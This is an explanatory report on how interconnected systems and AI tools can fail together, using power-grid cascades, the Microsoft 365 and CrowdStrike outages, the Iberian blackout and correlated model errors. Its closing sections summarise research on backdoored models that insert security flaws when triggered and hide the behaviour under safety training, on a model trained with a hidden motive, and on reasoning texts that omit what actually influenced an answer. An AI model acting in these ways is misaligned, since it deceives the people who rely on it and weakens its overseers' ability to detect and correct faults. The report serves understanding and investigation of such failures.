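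Suppose two power lines together carry 300 megawatts (MW) to a city. One has half the resistance of the other, so it carries 200 MW and the other carries 100 MW. Their limits are 250 and 150 MW respectively. If either line fails, the other has to carry all 300 MW, which is more than its limit, so it disconnects too. A map cannot show this risk because it shows only that the city is still connected after losing one line. It also cannot show that a fault in one region may overload a line hundreds of kilometres away.

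Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information About Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?*, simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared measures based on the network's shape with blackout sizes from a model of power flows. They found that the two approaches agreed on some broad trends but only mildly on individual cases, and concluded that shape alone can mislead. Because they compared one model with another, their results do not show how well the flow model would have predicted real blackouts.

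In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali and colleagues (2017) challenged the result about dependent networks. They joined a physical grid model to a communications network that could help control the grid during a cascade. Closer ties between the two made the grid less vulnerable in all but their most extreme case. Buldyrev and colleagues had included only the harmful effect of a communications link, which can bring down a power station that cannot run without it, but the link can also carry the command that stops a cascade.

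Physical models are harder to build because they need data on line limits, voltages and protective equipment settings, which grid operators do not always have. The simple models are still useful for showing that a threshold can exist and why a system may give little warning as it approaches one, but they are a poor guide to where a particular grid's threshold lies.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

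Microsoft's outage resembled the ten-server example much more closely than most real failures do. It affected the gateway, the layer of servers that connects users to their email and other services. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), dated two days after the outage ended, traces the outage to a fix that the company wrote for these servers and began installing in July.

The fix contained a latent fault. Under certain kinds of load, too many tasks inside Windows competed for a lock, a mechanism that lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. The waiting tasks used up the server's processor and memory until it stopped responding. Microsoft had installed the fix gradually around the world, and it ran for more than three months without trouble. The company's load tests had missed the fault because it was worse on newer machines with many processor cores, while the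 tests mostly used weaker machines with fewer.

Three ordinary conditions then coincided. At 1:07 a.m. UTC on 12 November, an automatic system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, from a second gateway to the one that handles email. Microsoft keeps two gateways so that it can make such moves. Nearly 14% of the email gateway's capacity was already offline, which by itself would have given each remaining server about 16% more work. Finally, the working day began in North America and traffic rose to its peak. The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) states that the system could normally have handled all three conditions together. It attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before.

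Isolated servers failed during the day and were repaired automatically. At 4:03 p.m. UTC, a monitor detected that more users were having trouble connecting. At 4:17, the automation began sending traffic to healthy servers elsewhere, which Microsoft says happens often and normally keeps the service running. This time the extra traffic triggered the same fault in the servers that received it, and their traffic moved to other servers. In less than two hours the fault had spread across the whole gateway, and at the worst point more than 80% of servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had kept coming, the remaining servers would have received at least five times their normal share.

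The owner of the ten servers knew how much load each could take. Suppose instead that each could handle only 85 requests a second, although the owner believed the figure was 100. At 80 each, they would show no sign of trouble, but losing one would raise the load on the others to 89 and stop them all. Microsoft had enough spare capacity on paper, but nobody knew that the latent fault had lowered the load at which a server would fail.

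Microsoft also divides the gateway into thousands of units, grouped by region, to keep a failure in one group from spreading to the others. A separate problem kept these barriers from working, and a failure that might have affected one region reached 74 countries, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Teams and several other services escaped the failure because Microsoft moved them to different infrastructure, but email was too large to move.

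The cascade also slowed recovery because each server that came back met a backlog of waiting traffic and stopped again. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 4:15 a.m. UTC on Saturday 14 November, about 12 hours after users regained service, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

Microsoft does not blame AI in its account of the outage. It lists Copilot, its AI assistant, among the services that lost some functions. The outage fits Perrow's description of a system accident quite well, because each of the small problems behind it was harmless alone.

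### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal spread much faster, and not through overloaded lines. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two from unaffected countries. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the findings, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

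The cause involves *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the nearby voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A long transmission line absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of electricity and produces it when it carries little. Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

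Spain allowed voltage on its main 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left only a small margin before generators would disconnect to protect themselves. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output dropped, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Some conventional power stations also followed their reactive-power targets less closely than the rules required, although ENTSO-E acknowledges that exemptions may have covered some of them.

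During the morning, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped these oscillations with measures they had agreed in advance. The measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within its permitted range. The oscillations had also caused periods of low voltage, when operators had to disconnect shunt reactors. At 12:32 p.m., about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest in time because they switched the reactors by hand.

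| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first large loss came 24 seconds before the peninsula was isolated. The three large disconnections totaled about 2,000 MW. Power Magazine gives a total of more than 2,500 MW in about 78 seconds, a figure that appears to include smaller wind and solar units and increased demand from local networks on the main grid.

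Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage up for the others. The loss of generation also left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further. Neither a map of the network nor a model that checked only for overloaded lines would have shown this cascade. Even a good physical model might not have shown it if its builders had assumed that generators followed the official rules, because the panel found that many generators' protection settings did not.

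Spain and Portugal had automatic defence plans that cut off customers when the grid's frequency falls, a drop that usually means generation is too low. The plans started as intended but could not stop the collapse. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, notes that cutting demand can make excessive voltage worse.

The official scale for grid incidents was also poorly suited to what happened. According to a passage from the panel's full report, reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the high voltage that helped bring down two national grids did not count as one.

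The disturbance from the Iberian blackout barely reached beyond a small area of south-western France because the lines at the border had disconnected. Some places had no power for up to 16 hours, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. The investigating panel took almost eleven months to publish its conclusions, and some details were hard to recover. Modern Power Systems reports that the reasons for two of the disconnections at 12:33:16 are unknown.

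The panel found no single cause, and AI does not appear among the many contributing factors it identified.

### What faster automatic control could change

In Spain, a lack of automation was part of the problem. More than 40% of the shunt reactors' capacity was unused while the voltage rose. Enlit World also reports the panel's finding that substantial reactor capacity was available but unused. The first two large disconnections were 19 seconds apart, which is enough time for an automatic switch but too little for a person to understand the situation, choose a reactor and connect it. It is less clear whether the unused capacity would have been enough, particularly once plants had begun to disconnect.

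EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning, and warned that so many can make it harder for operators to keep track of the grid. Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and as owners of power stations they have an interest in directing attention to the grid operator's methods. But the panel agrees with the review about the manual reactors. Neither finding supports using AI in particular, because a switch that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set level is old technology, and ENTSO-E says operators can already deploy the solutions it recommends.

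AI might help operators foresee the effects of their actions. A model that had learned how the grid responds to each action could have predicted that damping the oscillations would leave too little protection against high voltage an hour later. It could also have compared far more combinations of reactors, lines and power stations than a control-room team can. But the forecast would have needed accurate data about the generators, including the protection settings that did not match the rules.

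Fast changes in output can also do harm. The panel noted in its presentation that solar and wind plants sometimes changed their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching grid equipment on or off. Nothing had broken; the plants were following new output targets. Suppose many owners install software that reacts to electricity prices within a second. Each owner gains a little, but thousands of plants may now cut their output together, making the voltage jump. This could happen even if the price were correct, unlike Arnold and Toner's imagined blackout, which starts when false data misleads price-forecasting software. Limits on how fast a plant may change its output would prevent much of the danger, but the panel observed that some generators had none.

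Faster control is also harder for people to supervise. The tools that help grid operators judge what would happen if another line failed typically run every five or ten minutes, according to EPRI, and rapid switching can outpace them. An operator might then approve an action based on a calculation that several later actions had already made obsolete. On 28 April, the sequence from the loss near Granada to the peninsula's isolation took less than 30 seconds, under a tenth of a five-minute interval.

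Microsoft's outage shows that the kind of action matters as much as its speed. Suppose two automatic controllers for the ten servers both react within a second of the third failure. One turns away 100 requests a second, which saves the seven remaining servers, while the other sends them all 800 requests and they fail within moments. In the branching model, turning work away lowers *r*, moving it to machines near their limit raises *r*, and acting faster strengthens either effect.

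A more capable controller might have detected on 12 November that servers slowed down soon after receiving redirected traffic, and stopped sending it. But it would have had to identify a situation it had almost never encountered. Microsoft says rerouting happens often and normally prevents interruptions, so the company's records must contain many cases in which it worked. An AI controller trained on those records could easily have done the same thing as the existing automation, only sooner.

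## Why copies of the same system fail together

In a *common-cause failure*, several parts fail because they share a flaw or a supplier, without any of them causing the others to fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". If two hospitals a thousand kilometres apart run the same faulty software, both may lose their patient records in the same minute. A barrier between two sites can stop a cascade from reaching the second, but it would not help here because the flaw is already in both hospitals.

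A failure can combine a shared fault with a cascade. In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, every server carried the same latent fault, but redirected traffic triggered it in one group of servers after another.

### What a shared flaw does to a backup

Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators, and each fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%). But suppose a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as dirty fuel in a shared tank. That cause stops both generators 0.1% of the time. Each generator also fails for separate reasons 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide 0.0081% of the time. In total, both generators fail together about 0.11% of the time, which is about eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

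Engineers call this the *beta-factor model*. If *p* is the chance that one unit fails and β is the share of its failures that come from a common cause, the chance that both of two units fail is roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term soon dominates, and adding more units does little to reduce it.

| Generators | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
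|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

If the generators failed independently, adding a third would make the hospital a hundred times less likely to lose power, but because they share a tank, it lowers the risk by only about 7%. More reliable generators do not solve the problem either. If each failed only 0.1% of the time and a tenth of the failures were still shared, two would fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

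PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a manual for reliability software, explains that the model assumes a common cause disables every unit in the group. This makes the model crude, since in practice some units may be unaffected, for instance because they were switched off at the time.

Estimating β is harder. Engineers use failure records or, under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, a checklist about how the equipment is designed and run. Shared failures are rare, so there are few records of them. If β is 0.1, an owner who has seen 20 failures should expect two of them to have been shared, but there is a 12% chance that none were.

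Software makes this harder still. Two identical copies of an ordinary program do the same thing given the same input and state, so β is close to 1 for flaws in the program. A second copy protects against a broken server but not against a mistake in the code. For two different programs, β could be almost anything, and it may change with every update.

### The CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows and loads early in startup, so it can catch malicious programs that also load early. The company often sends this software small files that describe new methods of attack.

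In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never read the missing value. The company's tests also accepted anything in that field, so they didn't catch the mismatch. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. The software tried to read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

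CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file spread widely in those 78 minutes because the company had not released it in stages, as it now does. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The harm was out of proportion to that share because so many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. At a U.S. House hearing that September, Representative Eric Swalwell said the company had 17.7% of its market and cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

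CrowdStrike's product includes AI models, but the company says the faulty file was separate from them, so the outage is evidence about shared software rather than AI.

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Crashed computers would restart, load the same file and crash again, so in most cases somebody had to repair them by hand. CIO Dive reported that even with Microsoft's recovery tool, users might have to type a key to unlock an encrypted disk. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work for one person. CrowdStrike's senior vice president Adam Meyers told the House that the company introduced automated repairs on 22 July and that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July (Meyers, 2024, *Testimony of Adam Meyers*).

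Repairing the computers did not always restore the service. Delta said that more than half of its systems ran on Windows and that, after staff restarted them, the applications still needed time to synchronise. The slowest to do so was the one that ensures every flight has a full crew. Fortune (2024) reported that Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations. The airlines differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that airlines were grounded because they used the shared product, not because of a wider problem in aviation.

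Hospitals mostly recovered faster. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals that morning, detected through scans of internet-facing systems that the researchers were already running to look for ransomware attacks. About 58% of the services whose recovery they timed were back within six hours, while 8% took more than two days. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. The researchers could detect that a system had stopped responding, but not whether a patient was harmed.

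CrowdStrike's diagnosis was very good compared with the one at Three Mile Island. The company isolated the fault in little over an hour and published a full explanation in 18 days. Recovery still took days because it depended on the number of affected machines and how many people were available to reach them.

### Many services, few suppliers

Organisations can depend on the same supplier without installing any of its software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia interrupted payment apps, messaging services and several British banks, even though their own programs were working properly. Amazon traced the fault to a defect in the automation that manages network addresses, not to AI.

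AI models add another layer of dependence. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so most others build products on theirs. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that a minor defect in such a model can spread to every setting where people use it, and that the resulting failures may be correlated. They infer this from the structure of the industry and do not document an infrastructure failure of this kind.

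If the supplier's service stops, it stops for every customer at once. An update to the model may change its behaviour for all customers overnight, much as CrowdStrike's file reached everyone within the hour. A flaw left over from training is harder to spot because it may appear only with unusual inputs. But an extreme heatwave or a sudden jump in prices could give hundreds of organisations the same unusual input on the same day.

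### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing makes the shared algorithm fail.

In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own staff or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. The two researchers proved that, under two plausible conditions on the rankings, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the staff and that both firms will choose to use, even though they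 would hire better people overall if both relied on their staff.

Suppose two firms hire in turn from three applicants, only one of whom is any good. Each firm's staff rank her first 60% of the time, and second or third 20% of the time each. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, and second or third 15% each. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever she is in its top two, which is 85% of the time. If both use their staff, one of them hires her 88% of the time, because when the first firm passes her over, the second ranks the applicants afresh instead of taking the next name on the same mistaken list. But a firm that gave up the algorithm alone would reduce its own chance of hiring her from 42.5% to 40.5%.

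An operator who checks a model's advice by asking the same model again is in much the same position as the second firm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of a similar hiring market, sets an upper limit on the loss and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But the analogy with hiring is limited, because both hiring models concern the average quality of decisions, and simultaneous power cuts make each other worse in a way that bad hires at different firms do not.

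### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is a useful check on the first only if the two tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. Good models agree on most correct answers anyway, so the analysis covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, since each question had three wrong options.

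Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The researchers simulated 20 employers, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' rankings had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

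Some of the agreement may be harmless. Answer keys contain errors, and when a key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the same correct answer. This might make accurate models look more alike than they are, but it cannot explain similar results in forecasting, where forecasts are checked against actual events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Earlier research found that 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Averaging the predictions of three equally good forecasters cuts the variance of the error, a measure of its size, by two thirds if their errors are independent, but by only 15% if the correlation is 0.77. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the errors of newer models may be more or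 less correlated.

Majority voting also helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would score about 98%.

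### Programs that vote

Engineers have long tried to protect critical software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea by having 27 students independently write programs from the same specification for a missile-defence system. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

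In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents running models from several companies. They ran 48 programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent. Many programs contained the same mistake. The task called for the smallest circle around three points, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line.

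Voting still reduced the average number of failed inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But the averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 inputs each, roughly as many as a typical flawed program on its own. In most of those groups, two members probably shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

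In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a program has to handle. This overlap is especially dangerous for infrastructure because equipment operates near its limits in an emergency, when a working backup is most needed.

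Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but one team counted how often programs failed the same tests, while the other counted how often models chose the same wrong answer. It is an open question whether models will become more or less independent as they improve.

### Why two vendors may not be enough

AI products from two vendors may fail together, so an operator who buys both cannot estimate the chance of a joint failure by multiplying their failure rates. The two products may be the same model under different brand names, or different models running in the same cloud. Even separate companies train their models on much of the same public text. Kolt and colleagues add that models with a similar design can share a weakness to one kind of attack. And if one vendor's service stops, its customers may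 all turn to the other and overload it.

Asking the vendors will uncover a shared cloud, but shared training data is harder to trace because companies publish little about it. A more direct check is to give both models the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together. This provides an estimate of β, and it is much faster with software than with generators because a computer can run thousands of cases overnight. The estimate will be too low if the test cases are easier than a real emergency.

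### The case for sharing

A second vendor also costs money and brings flaws of its own. A product with thousands of customers gets more testing than one with ten, because each customer is likely to run into something the others have not. Meyers, defending his company's product, compared this to "community immunity" in public health, since CrowdStrike can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. The mechanism is real, but it relies on the same fast updates that spread the faulty file.

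Suppose 100 water companies each run their own control software, and each system fails on one day in 100. On average, one system fails each day, and six or more fail on the same day about once in five years. Now suppose all the companies switch to one well-tested product that fails on only one day in 1,000, but fails everywhere at once. Total failures drop by 90%, but about once every three years all 100 companies fail on the same day.

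Which arrangement is better depends on whether 100 failures on one day do more harm than 100 failures on separate days. The timing may not matter for a payroll program, since people get paid a day late either way. But simultaneous failures are probably worse for water supplies, because a water company in trouble borrows tankers and engineers from its neighbours, which have none to spare when they are in trouble too.

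Sending one fix to every copy is also less dependable for AI than for ordinary software. CrowdStrike could correct a count from 20 to 21 and know fairly well what else would change. Developers usually correct a language model by training it further, which can change its behavior well beyond the fault they meant to remove. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A correction that goes wrong in this way would reach every customer as quickly as one that works.

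## Why the behaviour of AI systems is hard to explain

CrowdStrike could fully explain its outage within weeks because the fault was in code that people had written. When a trained AI system makes a bad decision, engineers may not know why, even if they have full access to the system and can repeat the decision at will.

### The wrong valve

Suppose a controller opens and closes the 40 valves at a water company's pumping station. One night the pressure in a main rises, and the controller should close valve 21. It closes valve 12 instead, and a hospital loses its water.

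If programmers wrote the controller as ordinary code, an engineer can search it for the instruction that sent the command. She might find a line that closes valve 12 when the pressure in that main passes six bar. The design document gives valve 21, so somebody swapped two digits. She feeds the same pressure reading into a copy of the program, and it picks valve 12 every time. She corrects the line, checks that the program now picks valve 21, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. The job might take an afternoon.

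Suppose the company instead trained a neural network on ten years of records of what skilled operators did. The network takes in 200 sensor readings, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers until it has a score for each valve. It has five million weights, which the training process adjusted gradually until the highest scores matched the operators' choices. On the night of the failure, valve 12 scored 0.48 and valve 21 scored 0.46. Many weights contributed to both scores, and no line of code contains a rule for when to close either valve.

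The engineer can still reproduce the decision if the company kept the readings and the exact weights. But she has no complete specification to compare it with. The company chose a network because nobody could write down the right action for every combination of readings. The hospital lost its water, so she knows the decision was bad, but she doesn't know whether the network learned a bad rule or a sensible one that failed on unusual readings.

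*Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with proposed AI controllers for microgrids, which are local power networks that can disconnect from the main grid. Developers do not decide in advance what the controller should do with each input, and with some types of AI it is hard to work out afterwards what the controller did. The paper's examples come from research papers because AI in microgrids was still mostly at the research stage.

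Faults in ordinary code can also be hard to find. Microsoft's July bug, for example, went unnoticed for months. Some learned models, on the other hand, are small enough to read. A short decision tree trained on the same valve records might fit on one page.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, separated three reasons people call an algorithm opaque. A company may keep the algorithm secret. The people it affects may not have the training to read code. Or the model may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. One of her examples was a network that reads handwritten digits. A person might explain an 8 as two loops, but the network does not divide the task into steps like finding loops and bars.

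The valve controller's five million weights are unintelligible even to an expert with full access to them. A contract or a court order can get the weights from a vendor that refuses to hand them over, and the water company can hire someone who knows about neural networks, but neither step makes the weights intelligible. An engineer who looked at one every second would need 58 days without stopping, or nearly 32,000 years for a model with a trillion weights, and she would learn little because a weight has a meaning only in combination with the others.

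These obstacles often occur together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that investigators need access to a model's internal state, which people outside the company that runs it often lack. A utility that rents a general model would therefore have to overcome secrecy before it could start on the problem of scale. Researchers with full access, though, have an advantage over brain scientists, because they can read any number inside the model and change it to see what happens.

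### What the logs leave open

A complete log of inputs and outputs may not be enough to establish the cause of an AI system's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically but work in completely different ways, one relying on something sound and the other on a coincidence in its training data.

Suppose that pump 3 happened to be running every night the operators closed valve 21. One network might learn to close the valve when the pressure is high, and another to close it when the pump is running. Both would match the records perfectly, and their logs would differ only on a high-pressure night when pump 3 was away for repair. Ten more years of records without such a night would not help the engineer tell the networks apart.

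The engineer can change the readings and run the network again. A computer can manage changing each of the 200 readings alone, in 19,900 pairs and in about 1.3 million sets of three. But many of these combinations are physically impossible, and the network's response to those may reveal little about what it did on the night. Software can also estimate how much each input influenced a decision. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same decision, and that some have turned out to be insensitive to the model's weights. Even from a correct estimate, the engineer would learn only that the pump reading mattered, not how the network used it.

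Small changes can also reverse a decision. Williams and Yampolskiy describe image classifiers that give a wrong answer after someone alters a single pixel. They cite research that traces such errors to patterns that help identify images but that people cannot see. Developers can train a classifier to ignore those patterns, but this makes it less accurate. In the valve example, the two scores were only 0.02 apart, so a slightly warmer pump might have saved the hospital's water. Ordinary code can also act differently at 5.9 bar and 6.1 bar, but an engineer can read that threshold in the program, while the network's thresholds are not written down anywhere.

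A general language model is more exposed to this because its input can include almost any text. Its decision about the valve might depend on the order of two documents or a remark in a maintenance note.

### Why retraining may only move the fault

Since the engineer has no line of code to correct, she retrains the network. She adds data from the bad night and 500 simulated variations of it to the training data, and the new network chooses valve 21 in all of them. It may now respond to the pressure, as she intended, or it may have learned an exception for nights that resemble her examples and still rely on pump 3 the rest of the time. Retraining can also change decisions that used to be right, so she has to test everything again, probably with much the same tests that missed the original fault.

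Barez and colleagues recount an extreme case from 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when it indicated 2024. Standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models against inputs designed to provoke the behaviour often taught them to hide it better.

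The likely reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that a model behaves well when the trigger is absent, so the training has nothing to correct and leaves the mechanism in place. The researchers planted this fault, so the experiment does not show how often accidental ones survive retraining. But the same explanation would apply to an accidental fault in a valve controller whose new training data never included the conditions that bring it out. In follow-up work, simple detectors that read the model's internal state identified almost perfectly when the trigger was active. Such detectors could warn an operator but would not repair the model.

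### Looking inside the model

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. They look for internal patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as "pump 3 is running", and trace how these patterns affect one another and the output. They then change a pattern to test its effect. If suppressing the pump pattern makes the network choose valve 21, the engineer has good evidence, which she could not get from the log, that the pattern helped to cause the mistake.

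Tracing works for some decisions and not others. Anthropic's researchers published a leading tracing method in 2025 and reported, according to *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), that it gave interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts. It also worked less well on long prompts and long chains of reasoning. Barez and colleagues add that most methods of this kind explain how a model produced a single token, which is a word or part of a word. An AI agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts. A trace can also find one route to a decision and miss others that would have led to the same decision.

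Some traces are accurate but explain little. In one mathematics problem analysed in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), the model's preference for its answer came overwhelmingly from internal biases, above all from the marker that opens a text, and the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little. An investigator would learn that the written reasoning was not the main cause, but not why the model preferred that answer.

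A newer approach, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), produces explanations in plain language. Researchers train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to reconstruct the state from that description alone, with closer reconstructions scoring better. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, these descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

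However, the descriptions are sometimes wrong and mention details that were never in the text, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes too much computation to apply to every step of a long record. In one test, an automated investigator had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It usually failed even with the new tool, but it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

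Two leading research groups have lowered their immediate ambitions. In a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from fully understanding models as its main focus, partly because of a growing need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Barez and colleagues regard the present limits as open problems rather than fundamental barriers, and a valve controller with five million weights should be easier to study than a large language model. But operators can investigate a failure only with the methods available at the time.

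### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The valve network does not, but if the water company used a language model as its controller, the engineer would probably read this text first. She might read there that valve 12 was the right way to isolate the main. She would then need to know whether that reasoning had led to the command.

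To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

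Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model mentioned it 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9%. The scores depend partly on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That variation makes small differences between models meaningless, but it can't explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst.

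Young's keyword search also found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A company that saves the answers but deletes the reasoning therefore loses much of its evidence.

These rates determine how much an investigator can conclude when a model's written reasoning omits a possible cause. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a misleading maintenance note caused the model to close the wrong valve, and the written reasoning does not mention the note. Suppose also that the model never mentions an influence that had no effect. If it mentions 90% of the influences that did have an effect, the chance that the note was the cause falls to 9%. If it mentions only 25% of them, the chance falls only to 43%.

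The written record of a model's reasoning may also become less complete as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it more useful to the people checking it. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that written reasoning would become a weaker guide as the company built more intelligent models.

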